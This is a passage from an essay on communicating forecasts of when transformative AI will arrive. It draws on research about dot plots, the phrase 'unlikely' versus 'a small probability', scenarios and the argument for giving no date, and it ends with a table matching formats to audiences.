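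Kay and colleagues tested dot plots with 541 people, most of whom already used a bus-arrival app. Participants used graphs of predicted arrival times to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a bus would come within ten minutes. When the true answer was 50%, estimates typically varied by about 11 percentage points with the 20-dot plot and about 13 with an ordinary curve. People did no better with 100 dots than with the curve, perhaps because there were too many dots to count. People who used 20 dots were also more confident, and their confidence was somewhat related to their accuracy, which was not the case with the other graphs.

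A two-point improvement alone would not justify using an unfamiliar graph. Fernandes and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they measured decisions. By the last bus in the experiment, people shown 50 dots earned an expected 97% of the best possible payoff, 5 percentage points more than people shown no uncertainty, and their decisions were more consistent. People shown 20 dots or the cumulative curve did almost as well.

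These bus forecasts resemble AI forecasts more closely than the unemployment figures in the trust experiments do, because arrival times are also skewed towards late values. But a bus is due in minutes, and people in the experiment improved over dozens of attempts with immediate feedback, whereas transformative AI will arrive at most once. The results are good evidence that people can learn to use dot plots and weaker evidence that a newspaper reader would understand one at first sight.

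The graph readers like most may not be the one they understand best. In the first bus study, people found the smooth curve more attractive than the dots. Craig and colleagues also cite research in which the climate graphs people preferred were not the ones they understood best. Their review found support for bar charts and for icon arrays, which are grids of small symbols much like a dot plot. However, 12 of the 17 reviews it covered were about health, where graphs usually show how likely something is to happen to a patient, not when it will happen.

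### Words for small chances

A purely verbal version of the illustrative forecast might be "unlikely within five years and likely within fifty". This wording is short and easy to repeat, but it hides large differences in probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "unlikely" for any probability below 33%, so the word would cover both a 10% chance of arrival within 3 years and a 32% chance within 9 years.

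The choice of phrase also affects how readers see the experts. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people that compared negative phrases with positive ones. Negative phrases, such as "unlikely", draw attention to the possibility that something won't happen, while positive ones, such as "a small probability", draw attention to the possibility that it will.

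In the second experiment, 481 people in Britain read either "unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". If anything, "unlikely" conveyed a slightly higher probability, 24% on average against 19%. Yet when participants chose a reason to complete a sentence about a flood, 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why it would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility". When participants imagined a climate scientist making a statement in a televised discussion, 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the others if the statement used "unlikely", compared with 22% if it used "a small possibility".

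The fifth experiment left out the discussion and attributed the forecast to the IPCC. Its 802 participants estimated how many of 100 scientists would agree with one of four statements about global warming.

| Statement | Scientists thought to agree, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Unlikely to reach 3°C | 42 |
| A small probability of reaching 3°C | 59 |
| A 10–33% probability of reaching 3°C | 62 |
| Likely not to reach 3°C | 40 |

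The numerical range did as well as the positive phrase. Rewording the sentence to say what was likely did not help, at least when the new wording contained a "not". Concern about warming was similar for all four statements. The positive phrase did raise concern in the sixth experiment, so its effect on concern is uncertain.

A forecast of early AI arrival is better worded as "There is a small probability, about 18%, that AI will arrive within five years" than as "It is unlikely that AI will arrive within five years." One reason is that people associate "unlikely" with extreme outcomes. In the second experiment, 60% of participants completed an "unlikely" statement about sea-level rise with a value that none of the models on the graph they saw had produced, compared with 11% when the statement said "a small possibility". Readers who hear that AI is "unlikely" by 2031 may similarly assume that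 no serious forecaster expects it by then, although several do.

However, the benefit may be smaller for AI than for climate. In the sixth experiment, wording made little difference to perceived agreement when the projected change was larger than participants expected. The Swedish survey suggested that AI within five years is earlier than many people expect. Perceiving more agreement also doesn't always make readers' beliefs more accurate. Climate scientists largely agree about warming, so readers who see dissent are mistaken, but AI forecasters disagree about dates. A communicator who chooses the positive phrase should state this disagreement separately.

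The choice of words can also affect decisions. *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota, 2020) found that positive phrases led to more cautious choices than negative ones. In its role-playing game, people who read that a landslide had "a small probability" were more willing to evacuate than people who read that it was "unlikely". In the volcano study, fewer people chose to evacuate after reading a probability in words than after reading the equivalent number, and the difference was larger among scientists.

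Craig and colleagues conclude that numbers work better than words and that a combination may be best. The wording of the combination matters. In one experiment, a geologist who said "unlikely (20% likelihood)" lost more credibility when the event happened than one who gave only the number. Pairing the number with a positive phrase would avoid the word "unlikely", which seems to have caused the greater loss, but the experiment did not test such a pair.

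### Scenarios

A scenario describes one way events could unfold, giving readers a possible cause as well as a timeframe. The illustrative forecast could be split into three scenarios. In the first, AI starts to speed up its own development and the event happens within 5 years (18%). In the second, progress continues with setbacks and the event takes between 5 and 50 years (60%). In the third, progress stalls and the event takes more than 50 years or never happens (22%).

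Scenario reports for governments usually don't give probabilities. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published scenarios for AI up to 2030, like those in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Leaving out probabilities is understandable, since committee members can agree that something is possible long before they agree on how probable it is. But officials who receive three scenarios without probabilities may treat each as a one in three chance or settle on the middle one.

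The more serious danger is that people mistake a scenario for a prediction, as many did with *AI 2027*. Even when a scenario comes with a probability, it may apply only to the date and not to the story. Suppose the early scenario above adds three details, such as which company gets there first, and each has a 50% chance of being right, given the ones before it. The event still has an 18% chance of happening within five years, but this version of it has only about a 2% chance. The added details make the scenario more vivid but less likely to come true, and critics can later cite a wrong detail as if it discredited the date.

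Official reports on sea-level rise have struggled to present outcomes whose probability experts cannot confidently estimate. Kopp et al. reviewed how the IPCC and regional bodies had presented such uncertainty, and how policy guidance then simplified it for practical use. According to Rutgers' *Assessment of How Climate Scientists Communicate Risk Shows Imperfections, Improvements*, reports have described the measurable part of the risk accurately but have often oversimplified the rest or explained it confusingly, which could lead policymakers to neglect the highest possible rises. For AI, the comparable mistake would be to omit a very early arrival because experts could not agree on its probability. A report can avoid this by describing early arrival as a scenario and explaining that there is no agreed probability.

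### Giving no date

Some campaigners for a pause in advanced AI development think people should spend much less time on dates. They argue that the risk is already high enough to act on, and that a plan that has to change with every new forecast is fragile. In their experience, people abandon projects that would have the most effect in 2029 for quicker but worse ones, because they treat the median date as the end of all useful work. They say dates also frighten newcomers and encourage opponents to quibble about the forecast instead of addressing the evidence of danger. They think advocates should choose and defend policies that make sense whenever advanced AI arrives.

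People who value forecasts reply that the mistake is planning for a median, and that presenting the full distribution corrects it. They also say that most officials do not yet believe powerful AI could arrive within a decade, and that careful forecasts have helped persuade some of them. Both sides want policies that would work across a wide range of dates, but they disagree about whether the public needs to hear the range.

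The case for silence is strongest for inexpensive measures that need doing only once, such as giving a regulator the legal power to act in an emergency, and much weaker when the cost depends on timing. Suppose a government funds a safety programme at £1 billion a year until transformative AI arrives. Under the illustrative forecast, the programme has an even chance of costing more than £17 billion, a 10% chance of costing less than £3 billion and a 10% chance of costing more than £100 billion. The cost has the same width ratio as the forecast. A finance ministry will ask how long the programme is likely to last, and a campaigner who won't discuss dates can't answer.

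The case for a pause also depends on when dangerous AI will arrive. If it is three years away, a pause now may be the last chance to prepare, but if it is 90 years away, a pause could delay medical and economic benefits for decades while preventing little harm in the meantime. A pause might be worthwhile in both cases, but its supporters can show that only by comparing them.

Timing also affects which long projects are worth starting. In 2009, Ord helped to found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It took 17 years to grow beyond 10,000 members. The illustrative forecast gives only an even chance that a similar project starting today would have that much time. Whether that is a good bet may depend on the founder, but no founder can judge it without hearing a probability.

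Declining to give a date could also look evasive, as giving a wide range sometimes does. A campaigner might reduce that risk by stating the forecast once, including how likely the true date is to fall within the range, and then explaining why the policy does not depend on it.

### Matching the format to the reader

The table pairs formats with the readers they seem to suit. "Yes" means that researchers have compared the format with an alternative for a similar purpose, but only using much narrower forecasts. "Partly" means that they have tested something similar to the format.

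| Audience and purpose | Suggested format | Directly tested? |
|---|---|---|
| News readers who will see one sentence | Median, with an 80% interval and its coverage | Partly: LeClerc found a small gain in trust from adding a range with its coverage to a climate projection |
| Readers with time for a graphic, who want to judge the chances themselves | 20 dots in labelled groups | Partly: Kay and colleagues tested ungrouped dots for bus times |
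| Analysts who use forecasts repeatedly | 50 dots or a cumulative curve | Yes: Fernandes and colleagues, for bus times |
| Anyone who needs to hear about a small chance of early arrival | "A small probability, about 18%" | Partly: Juanchich and colleagues tested the phrase and a numerical range separately, for climate |
| Officials comparing plans that take different lengths of time | Probabilities for 5, 10, 25 and 50 years | Partly: the cumulative curve in the bus experiment |
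| Officials with a fixed term or budget period | Probabilities divided by that period | No |
| Planners checking how a policy might fail | Several scenarios, each with a probability | No |
| Voters deciding on a cheap measure that is useful at any date | The policy first, with the forecast stated once | No |
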